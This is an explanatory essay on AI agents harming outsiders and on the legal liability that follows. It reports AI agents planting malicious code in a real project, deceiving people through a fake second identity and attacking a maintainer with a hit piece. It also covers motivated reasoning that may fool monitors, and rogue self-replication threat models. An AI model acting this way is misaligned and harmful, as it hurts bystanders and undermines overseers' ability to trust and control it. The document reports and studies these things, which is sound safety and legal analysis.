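The behaviour appeared in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%), as both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from the same run. These percentages are a poor basis for comparing the models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that AISI has not shown that it tested the models under matching conditions. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

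In the most serious run, names in the exercise happened to match names on the internet, which led the agent to two software developers who had nothing to do with the test. It wrongly concluded that it could get into the simulated network by planting malicious code in an open-source program that one of them maintained. Anyone could propose a change to the program, so the agent could write and submit the code itself, but it needed a human maintainer to approve it.

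The agent packaged the malicious code with a genuine fix and kept trying to get it accepted for 34 hours. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was dangerous, the agent denied it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless and used a second false identity to vouch for the code. It then used the first identity to thank the second for its independent check. The agent also sent messages and files directly to the developers under invented names. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. If the maintainer had approved the code, they would have unknowingly become the agent's surrogate.

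According to AISI, nobody had told the agent to deceive people or told it not to. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents in other runs had everything they needed for the intended solution and still went outside the exercise.

### Telling the agent that its target was real

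The agent had called the developers "personas", as if the designers of the exercise had invented them. AISI's first report left open whether the agent had understood that they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the attack. A model on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it about the plan.

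After about four facts about the victim had been added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When it continued the task instead, it attacked in every trial, even with all 16 facts. The researchers then added a section that said DO NOT ATTACK, and the model attacked in only 3 of 25 trials. However, an operator can use such a rule only for dangers they have thought of in advance.

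Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning". In one example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect the cause is training that rewards finishing tasks, but they admit that their evidence is indirect.

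Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the replay experiments, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said attacking would hurt a real person. Anthropic replayed the incident separately. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

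False reasoning of this kind can also mislead the agent's supervisors, because a person or program checking the model's written reasoning may accept that the victim is part of a game. Järviniemi and colleagues say that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident for this reason. Anthropic says in The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in AISI's test immediately. Both statements may be true, since they concern different incidents.

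### What the tests imply for ordinary use

The public can't buy either model in the configuration that AISI tested, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The hacking task and the missing filters were unusual, but the internet access was not, since Luna and Gaskell also had it. The filters would have made the malicious code much harder to produce, but filters designed to stop hacking may not stop an agent from writing to a stranger under a false name.

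AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on them to find out whether what happened in July was a one-off. Each model began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether it then attacked someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
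| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops at practical obstacles may continue once they are gone. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up because it could not get an email account or register with GitHub, where programmers share and review code. The account checks that held up the AI Village agents in 2025 can evidently hold up a much stronger model too.

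Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that their behaviour was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models behave better or merely recognise tests better. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet. Every scenario was also a hacking challenge, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would treat a caterer who refused a booking.

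### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free and widely used software library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a minor speed improvement. Willison (2026) reports that the agent was responding to a request the project had labelled as a good first task, and that it apparently ran on OpenClaw, the program behind Gaskell. The project required human contributors, so Shambaugh closed the submission.

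The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent had searched his past contributions, constructed a story about hypocrisy and accused him of selfishness. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". The project did have roughly that policy. The post didn't get the code accepted, and the agent later published an apology.

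For several days nobody admitted to running the agent. In mid-February its operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without human help. According to The Decoder, the operator apologized to Shambaugh and claimed they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. Shambaugh's follow-up post, listed in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), includes the agent's personality file, which instructed it to have strong opinions, push back and not stand down when it was right.

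If the operator is telling the truth, they chose the general goal, supplied the accounts and encouraged a combative manner, while the agent chose the victim and the method. But the operator is anonymous and has an obvious reason to avoid blame, so their statement is weak evidence. 404 Media also warns that people had recently posed as AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The July tests are much better evidence that an agent can pressure people without being told to, because AISI has the full records. Shambaugh's case matters because it happened outside a laboratory, to someone who had never agreed to take part in an experiment.

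### An agent with no operator

AISI shut down all its runs within an hour of discovering the problem, and MJ Rathbun's operator could have switched the agent off at any time. In 2024, METR described the threat of "rogue replication", in which agents copy themselves, pay their own costs and operate under no one's control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly defines the term as a population of agents that keeps running after its original task ends, without anyone's authorisation. An organisation may believe it has retired such agents while outsiders can still trace their actions to it.

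Kinniment and colleagues at METR had already listed the necessary abilities in 2023. They said an agent must be able to make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and use it to get more computing power. It must also be able to install itself on new machines, along with its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They didn't require the agent to steal its own weights, because somebody else might leak them first.

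Income pays for computing power, which runs more copies, and those copies earn more income. The population can grow this way only if the average copy earns more than it costs to run. Luna is a discouraging example, because its shop's sales roughly equalled the bill for its AI models alone. Fraud would be a more plausible source of income because it has lower overheads.

Computing power is easier to rent than a shop, but sellers usually require a payment card and may ask who is renting. An OpenClaw agent needs less computing power than an agent that runs its own model, because it consists largely of text files and paid access to a company's model. Copying the files is trivial, but the company can cut off access to the model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post about agents of this kind, describes Moltbunker, a project that promised to let agents copy themselves across a network with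 no central gatekeeper. According to the post, Moltbunker is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year.

To survive, the population would need copies in enough places that no single owner or government could remove them all. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that if some copies are better at surviving and spreading than others, they will come to dominate, whatever goals people originally gave them. This selection would take many generations of copies that differ from one another, and nobody has yet observed a first generation.

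METR gave rogue replication lower priority than other threats, and there is a good case for that. Most adults can earn a living and rent a server, so agents that could do only this would mainly add to the number of ordinary fraudsters. Agents able to cause a catastrophe would need at least expert skills, and a model with those skills would already be dangerous in a criminal's hands or inside its developer's data centre. One argument against the lower priority is that a secret human project needs employees, who can talk or get caught, whereas a population of capable agents could do without most of them.

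### Tests of self-replication skills

AISI has tested the separate skills since 2025. Black, Stickland and colleagues created RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that covers obtaining resources, copying model weights out of a system, installing them elsewhere and staying there. Five leading models of the time did not pose a credible threat, but they succeeded at many of the tasks. They could rent cloud computers, for instance, but struggled to pass identity checks and keep a copy running reliably. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups when it had ten tries at each task, though a bank is unlikely to allow that many attempts after rejecting a forged passport.

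Success rates then rose quickly. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, put them at about 5% for 2023 models and about 60% for the best 2025 models. It also cautioned that the tasks were simplified and that agents would be unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions, where they must complete every stage in sequence while people try to stop them. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13% of the time.

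More recent experiments have combined some of the stages. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports agents that broke into other computers and copied themselves onto them, in one case along a chain of machines in different parts of the world. It treats people who deliberately release such agents as a separate danger from agents that start copying themselves on their own initiative, which it says face additional barriers. METR, in a study from early 2026 that Vermes describes in *Rogue's Gallery*, expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to remove within months.

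### Refusing and reporting

An agent that lived on cryptocurrency and rented or hacked computers might need very few people. It would still need someone to pass a bank's identity check, sign for premises or equipment, or approve something only a human may approve, as in July, and that person can refuse. AISI credits human review, good security practice and caution about AI-generated code with preventing the worst outcomes, but adds that the margin was sometimes narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

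When one person refuses, an agent can ask somebody else. If 95% of people would refuse a request, an agent that asked 50 people separately would still have a 92% chance of finding at least one helper (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). But if 5% would help, 10% would make a report that ended the whole attempt, and the rest would ignore the message, the agent would succeed only a third of the time, even with no limit on how many people it could contact. These percentages are invented, but they show why a few people who report can protect more than a large number who just delete the message.

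Reporting an agent helps only if someone can act on the report. In July the bystander's warning reached the maintainer, who could reject the code, and AISI could end the run. GitHub later helped remove what the agent had left behind. But MJ Rathbun was still active on the site after Shambaugh had gone public. If an agent had no operator to contact, hosting companies and payment firms would have to track down each copy separately. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes searching public information for traces of agents outside human control. Complaints from people those agents had approached would be an obvious place to start.

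Agents can also make reports less believable, as the July agent tried to do with its false second reviewer. People may help an agent despite their suspicions, as the TaskRabbit worker did in 2023.

Speaking up can also hurt the person who does it. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* says that Shambaugh came forward "at tremendous cost to his privacy". Ars Technica then covered his story with quotations that an AI had made up, and had to withdraw the article. All this happened after he turned down one small change to a free charting library, and a volunteer who has read about it may find it easier to approve the next one.

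## Who is responsible when hired people carry out an agent's crime

In Krook's main example, a user tells an agent only to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme, in which members earn mainly by recruiting new members. It hires people on Fiverr to run the company and its weekly meetings, and it writes a fringe religion to inspire the followers. The user never wanted a crime and doesn't check on the agent for weeks.

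A conviction normally requires a prohibited act and a guilty mind, which can mean intention, knowledge or recklessness depending on the crime. Krook looks for both in the workers, the user, the developer and the agent, mainly under English law, and concludes that there may be nobody to convict. However, he gets some of the case law wrong, and victims can sometimes be compensated without a conviction.

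### What the workers knew

A person who helps with a crime is guilty only if they know the essential facts that make it one. Krook takes this rule from Johnson v Youden, a 1950 case about a builder who charged £250 more for a house than the law allowed. Two of the solicitors who handled the sale didn't know about the extra money, so they were not guilty. A third knew, but had read the statute and concluded that the payment was legal. The court found him guilty because ignorance of the law is no defence.

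Krook suggests that a mistaken belief that the agent's activity is legal might protect workers. Under the 1950 rule, it protects them only if they are mistaken about the facts. Whoever drew up the scheme's payment rules would know that the members' earnings came from new recruits, so they could hardly claim such a mistake. The person who booked a room for the weekly meeting might know only that there was a meeting, so the rule might protect them.

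Many workers would fall between these two, suspecting something and preferring not to ask. English courts treat deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as knowledge. The US Supreme Court set out a similar test in 2011. The defendant must have believed a fact was probably true and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Carelessness alone does not meet either test, but someone who accepts $150 to open a verified bank account for a stranger, and is careful not to ask why, is at real risk under both.

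### Innocent agents, with software above them

A worker who really doesn't know they are helping with a crime is an innocent agent. Krook imagines a terrorist plot that an AI splits into errands for different people: buying fertiliser, buying a backpack, renting storage, finding out where a big sporting event will be held and getting tickets. Each errand is legal, and no worker can see the plot. In such cases, the law holds the person who used the innocent helper guilty of the crime.

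An early example is the 1570s case of Saunders and Archer. John Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murdering the child, while his wife was guilty of nothing. Alexander Archer had advised Saunders to use poison, but the judges held that he was not an accessory to the child's death because he had agreed only to the killing of the wife. A user whose agent goes further than asked is in a position rather like Archer's.

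Krook's modern authority is R v Cogan and Leak (1975), in which Leak persuaded his friend Cogan to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent. Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak* explains that the trial court convicted Cogan of rape and Leak of aiding and abetting it. According to the case summary *Regina v Cogan and Another*, the appeal judges acquitted Cogan because he had genuinely believed that she consented, even though the belief was unreasonable. They upheld Leak's conviction for aiding and abetting because he had used Cogan "as a means to procure a criminal purpose". Krook wrongly writes that Cogan was not charged and that Leak was found guilty as the principal, or main offender.

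Despite his ignorance, Cogan was tried and convicted before he was cleared. The law has since become stricter, because a belief in consent must now be reasonable. An honest mistake may not spare a hired worker a trial, and it is not a defence to every crime.

In both cases, the person directly above the innocent helper wanted a crime. In the pyramid scheme, the agent is directly above the workers, and the law can't find software guilty. A court could consider the user instead, but this user didn't want a crime either. Innocent agency generally covers people who deliberately act through somebody else. A father who forgets a loaded shotgun on the kitchen table has not deliberately acted through the child who fires it, though a court may ask whether his carelessness was bad enough to be criminal. It would have to ask much the same about a user who gave an agent a bank card and stopped watching.

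### The user and the developer

Krook marks this user as not liable because there was no intent, but some crimes don't require intent, and his own example may be one of them. Since 2008, UK consumer law has made it an offence for a trader to set up, run or promote a pyramid scheme, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the trader knew it was one. The trader can avoid conviction by proving that the cause was outside their control and that they took all reasonable precautions. No court has decided whether someone whose agent starts a business counts as a trader. If so, a user who wrote one sentence of instructions and then didn't check on the agent for weeks would struggle to prove they took reasonable precautions.

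For other crimes, such as criminal damage, recklessness is enough. In England, a person is reckless if they are aware of a risk and unreasonably take it. Reports such as AISI's account of its July 2026 tests make it easier to argue that users know agents can break rules to finish a task, but the prosecution still has to prove that the particular user was aware of the risk. Recklessness alone is not enough for fraud, which requires dishonesty.

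The user's legal position changes once they come back and see the scheme the agent has set up. If they let it continue, they do so knowingly, and if they keep the proceeds, they risk a money-laundering charge. Krook's innocent user must therefore shut the scheme down to remain innocent.

The developer is further from the crime. English law punishes gross negligence that causes death, but that offence would not apply to a pyramid scheme. It can also be hard to convict a company when thousands of employees each knew only a small part of what it was doing. Krook suggests borrowing the Australian idea of "systems intentionality", under which a court can infer a company's state of mind from the way it operates. Australia's High Court reasoned along these lines in 2024, in a consumer law case against a college that had removed safeguards protecting students from unwanted enrolment debts. By the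 same reasoning, a developer that removed a filter it knew was stopping fraud would struggle to claim that nobody there meant any harm.

### A user who wants the crime

The case is much easier if the user asks for a pyramid scheme, and Krook agrees that this user is guilty. The user may have had to jailbreak the model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards), and the chat logs would be useful evidence of intent. Krook suggests charging the user as an accessory or with conspiracy. Neither charge fits very well if the user acted alone and the workers knew nothing, because conspiracy requires an agreement with another person and an accessory helps with somebody else's crime. A court would more likely treat the user as the principal, who committed the crime through innocent workers, and the use of software to direct them would not change that.

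If police catch this user early, though, having no human partner could help the defence. Two people who agree on a crime are guilty of conspiracy even if they never carry it out. Krook cites a 1985 case in which men agreed to shoot a friend in the leg if he was convicted of burglary, so that he would get a lighter sentence. A user who works out the same plan with an agent has not agreed it with another person, so prosecutors would have to prove that the user had gone beyond mere preparation.

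The agent may also go further than the user wanted, for example by blackmailing members who try to leave the scheme. Krook says a user who intended one crime is responsible for another if they foresaw it as a possible outcome. He takes this rule from Chan Wing-siu (1984), but the UK Supreme Court rejected it in R v Jogee (2016), holding that the law had been wrong to treat foresight as if it were intention. Foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer that the defendant intended to help with the further crime.

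That intention can be conditional. Bank robbers who bring a gun may hope not to use it, but a jury can still conclude that they intended to fire it if they met resistance. But someone who encourages a friend to borrow a bicycle without permission is not guilty of theft if the friend decides to keep it. A user who only knew that blackmail was possible therefore has a better defence than Krook allows. A user who told the agent to stop members leaving "whatever it takes" is more like the armed robbers.

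Krook makes the opposite mistake about helpers by saying that workers who assisted a robbery without encouraging it are immune if the user decides not to go through with it. That was roughly the law before the Serious Crime Act 2007, which the Jogee judgment quotes. Under the Act, a person commits an offence by doing something capable of assisting a crime if they intend to assist it, or if they believe that the crime will happen and that their act will help. A person who acted reasonably has a defence. A worker who teaches lock-picking to a customer he believes is about to rob a bank can be guilty even if the robbery never takes place.

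### Several agents, and how large the gap is

In Krook's most complicated scenario, the user's agent recruits other agents, perhaps built by different developers, which then hire the workers. He compares this structure to terrorist cells, in which each branch knows little about the others. The extra layers of software don't excuse a user who intended the crime. In English law, another person's free and informed decision can break the link between a defendant's act and its result, but software doesn't make such decisions. However, the layers make the user's intention harder to prove, because the evidence may be spread across several companies' records.

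If the user had no criminal aim, each extra layer makes it less likely that they foresaw the result. The agents might also belong to several users, each of whom asked for something legal. One user's agent might look for investors, another's write sales material and a third's pay commissions, and together they might produce a fraud that no human ordered. This is the strongest case for a gap in criminal guilt, but it is still hypothetical.

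Krook assesses the liability of four parties in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 outcomes, he finds clear liability in one, possible liability in ten and none in nine. These numbers make the gap in liability look much larger than it is. Five of the nine are for the agent itself, which can't be liable, just as a getaway car can't. Justice also doesn't require all four parties to be guilty, and in every scenario at least one human could be convicted if they had the necessary knowledge. A true gap, in which no one is criminally guilty, arises only if the user neither intended the crime nor knowingly risked it, none of the workers knew about it, and the crime requires a guilty mind.

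### Getting the money back

The members of the pyramid scheme can sue without proving that anyone committed a crime. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the legal puzzle about an agent's intent disappears once we see that courts use intent to assign blame or manage risk. Courts have long inferred intent, or attributed one person's intent to another, for these purposes. Gervais and Nay would likewise attribute an agent's conduct to identifiable people, using existing rules such as those that make employers responsible for what their employees do.

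Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that the law should presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They would also require reasonable care from the people who design and use the program, even where a human who did the same thing would be liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly. Nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human assistant with software. If the user had hired a human manager who sold pyramid memberships on their behalf, the members could have sued the user, and they should be able to do so when the manager is a program.

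Ayres and Balkin defend this by arguing that the law considers a defendant's state of mind partly to protect freedom. People might stay silent if they could be punished for an innocent remark that frightened somebody, so American prosecutors must show that a person who made online threats understood their effect. A program has no such freedom to protect. This argument is convincing when the result is an order to pay damages, as it mostly is in their two worked examples, defamation and copyright. It is much less convincing when the result is prison, because the person imprisoned would be a human user, whose freedom does matter.

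An employer is usually liable for harm that an employee causes during a small detour from the job, but not when the employee goes off on a "frolic" of their own. *Acting with AI* (2026) applies this distinction, together with strict product liability, to "autonomous drift", in which an agent does something harmful that neither the user chose nor the developer specifically foresaw. The pyramid scheme looks more like a detour, since the agent was still making money for the user as instructed. MJ Rathbun's attack on a volunteer programmer is harder to classify, because the agent was meant to contribute code and a hostile blog post is only loosely connected to that task.

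A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Claimants must still prove their case, and defendants may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. The law doesn't create criminal liability.

Foreseeability may be less of an obstacle than Krook suggests. He argues, following Matthias, that developers can't be responsible for behaviour they couldn't predict. But a negligence defendant generally has to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it comes about. In 1963, the House of Lords awarded compensation to a boy burned when a paraffin lamp exploded at an unguarded manhole. It was enough that a child could foreseeably be burned by the lamp, even though nobody could have expected the explosion. Similarly,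 a developer doesn't need to foresee a pyramid scheme with its own religion if it could foresee that an agent told to make money might cheat people.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue developers. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. If the technology is too complex for the claimant to fully prove a defect or causal link, the court must presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. A developer owes no less because a third party, such as a hired worker, contributed to the harm.

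None of this would help the pyramid scheme's members much. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses, and English negligence law rarely compensates people who have lost only money. The members would do better to claim that the scheme deceived them and demand their payments back from the company or whoever received the money. If the money is in the user's account, they have a good chance of recovering it. If the agent has spent it on wages and computing power and the user has no savings, they may get nothing even if they win.

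Scholars disagree about how much the law on compensation should change. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) recommends targeted refinements rather than an overhaul, such as treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American manufacturers are strictly liable, meaning liable even if they were careful. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks ordinary negligence is better suited to general-purpose AI models, partly because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to others. Strict liability is easier for victims, because the developer holds most of the evidence about how careful it was.

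### The Leyton warehouse fire

Courts already deal with crimes whose organiser is out of reach. On 20 March 2024, arsonists attacked a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite equipment bound for Ukraine. The CPS, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, put the cost at about £1 million. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had recruited Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old who arranged the attack from his bedroom. Earl enlisted Jake Reeves, who recruited three men to start the fire, according to *First case under the National Security Act 2023 concludes*, by the barristers' group 6KBW.

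Earl and Reeves pleaded guilty to aggravated arson, which requires at least recklessness about endangering life. Counter Terrorism Policing reports that, under the National Security Act, Earl also admitted preparatory conduct and Reeves admitted agreeing to accept a material benefit from a foreign intelligence service. In October 2025, they received a combined 29 years in prison. Reeves's sentence was 12 years, according to KRDO. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Rex -v- Dylan Earl and others* (2025) names six defendants, none of them a Russian handler.

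The court could convict these men without the handler because their guilt depended on what they did and knew. If Earl's contact on Telegram had been a program, the arson charges would have been just as strong. The national security charges might have been weaker, since they require a link to a foreign power. The case's closest parallel to Krook's innocent worker is a man accused of driving the group to the site, who denied knowing about the arson and was acquitted.

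Someone can be guilty of a crime without knowing its purpose, and that purpose can also affect the sentence. The judge in a case about a London warehouse fire found that it had a "terrorist connection" whether or not the men knew it, according to 3FM's *Gang involved in arson attack on London warehouse for Wagner Group jailed*. Such a finding generally leads to a longer sentence, so a person who agrees to burn a building for an unknown customer can spend extra years in prison because of the customer's motives.

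In a similar case in November 2025, a Lithuanian court sentenced a Ukrainian to more than three years in prison for setting fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius when he was a teenager. Recruiters had promised him €10,000 and a used BMW. Prosecutors linked the attack to Russian intelligence, but again the court could punish only the person who had been hired.

Convictions like these may deter some recruits, but they don't stop the recruiter from hiring others. The judge in London noted that a warehouse in Spain was attacked ten days after the Leyton fire, and that Earl had discussed another attack in the Czech Republic. An AI agent could likewise advertise for replacements as soon as its hired workers were imprisoned.

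A person hired to commit arson also almost certainly knows it is a crime, but people hired for surveillance may not realize they are helping to commit one. If an agent splits the tracking of one person among several workers, as in JURIST's example, all of them may be innocent, but the user who told the agent to find out everything about that person's routine is not. The case then depends on whether the police can identify the user, for example through the hiring platform's payment records.

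### Who should carry the risk

Krook recommends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for both users and workers when the risk is common knowledge. For users, he suggests copying the Animals Act 1971, which makes keepers pay for harm their animals cause. He says the rule applies when a keeper knows that the species is dangerous, but this confuses two separate rules. The keeper of a tiger is liable whatever they knew about it, while the keeper of a dog is usually liable only if they knew that this dog had a dangerous tendency. Most agents would fall under the rule for dogs, so a user whose agent had never misbehaved would not be liable. To close the gap in compensation, the law would have to apply the rule for tigers to agents.

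There is a good case for making users liable in money claims for what their agents do, even when the users are not at fault. The user chooses the goal, can limit the agent's spending and keeps any profit, and compulsory insurance could cover users who can't pay. Criminal liability without fault would be much harsher. A possible model is the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, which can make an owner guilty when a dog is dangerously out of control, even if the owner had no reason to expect it. Parliament could justify a similar offence for people who release agents with no means of stopping them, but it would be excessive for someone whose shopping assistant made one strange purchase.

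Strict liability for workers is the weakest of Krook's proposals. Someone paid $10 for a photograph has little money to compensate anyone and can't find out what the other workers are doing. Krook warns that if the user is anonymous, the police will have a strong incentive to blame the workers, because they can't find anyone else. A better rule would punish workers who ignore clear warning signs. The offence Reeves admitted already works roughly this way, because it covers people who ought reasonably to have known that a foreign intelligence service was paying them. A similar rule could apply to a person who opens a bank account in their own name and gives a stranger the password.

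Krook also considers making it a crime to jailbreak a model. Prosecutors could then bring a charge even when the intended harm never happened, but researchers jailbreak models to find weaknesses, so the offence would have to require intent to cause harm. He doubts that the law can require human approval of an agent's decisions, because an agent makes hundreds of them and it is often unclear which are critical. That is a fair objection to approving every email, but hiring a stranger is rarer and easier to recognise, so requiring approval for each new hire would be practical for most operators. It would also have stopped the pyramid scheme on its first day if the user had read the approval request.

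The law could require hiring platforms to verify who is behind each account and keep records for investigators. Since many of the harder cases depend on finding the user, this may be the most useful change for its cost. It would not help against someone using a stolen identity or a money mule.

Krook proposes strict criminal liability for developers whose agents cause society-wide harm, as the law already imposes for some chemical pollution. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a factory can usually measure what it releases, while no developer has managed to block every jailbreak. A "failure to prevent" offence would be fairer. Under the UK's version for fraud, in force since September 2025, a large organisation is guilty if an employee or other associated person commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent it. A program probably doesn't count as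 an associated person, but Parliament could extend the offence to cover AI agents. Developers would then have to keep evidence of their tests and act on the results.

Another approach is to build agents that obey the law. Cullen O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and two colleagues argue in a 2025 law review article that agents able to understand the law should have a duty to comply with it. As Krook describes the idea, developers would have to build law-following agents, operators could be strictly liable for using any others, and users would have to avoid illegal ones. An agent that can design a pyramid scheme can surely recognise one, so this approach could have prevented the scheme in Krook's example. But an agent may recognise a wrong and still commit it. In AISI's experiments, Mythos 5 said when asked that an attack would harm a real person, and then carried it out when working on the task.

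Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor have suggested penalties for the AI itself, outside criminal law. They argue that penalties could deter an AI that factors them into its calculations, even though they don't think a machine can deserve blame. That might work for a trading program that explicitly maximises profit, but it is much less clear that a language model factors in penalties this way.

Krook rejects punishing AI, mainly because nobody can say what to punish. If the law bans one instance of a model, the user can start another in a new chat window. If it bans the whole model, millions of people lose a tool because of what one copy did. Fining a company that holds the agent's money, such as Arbel's proposed A-corp, would impose a loss, but the company's human owners would bear it.
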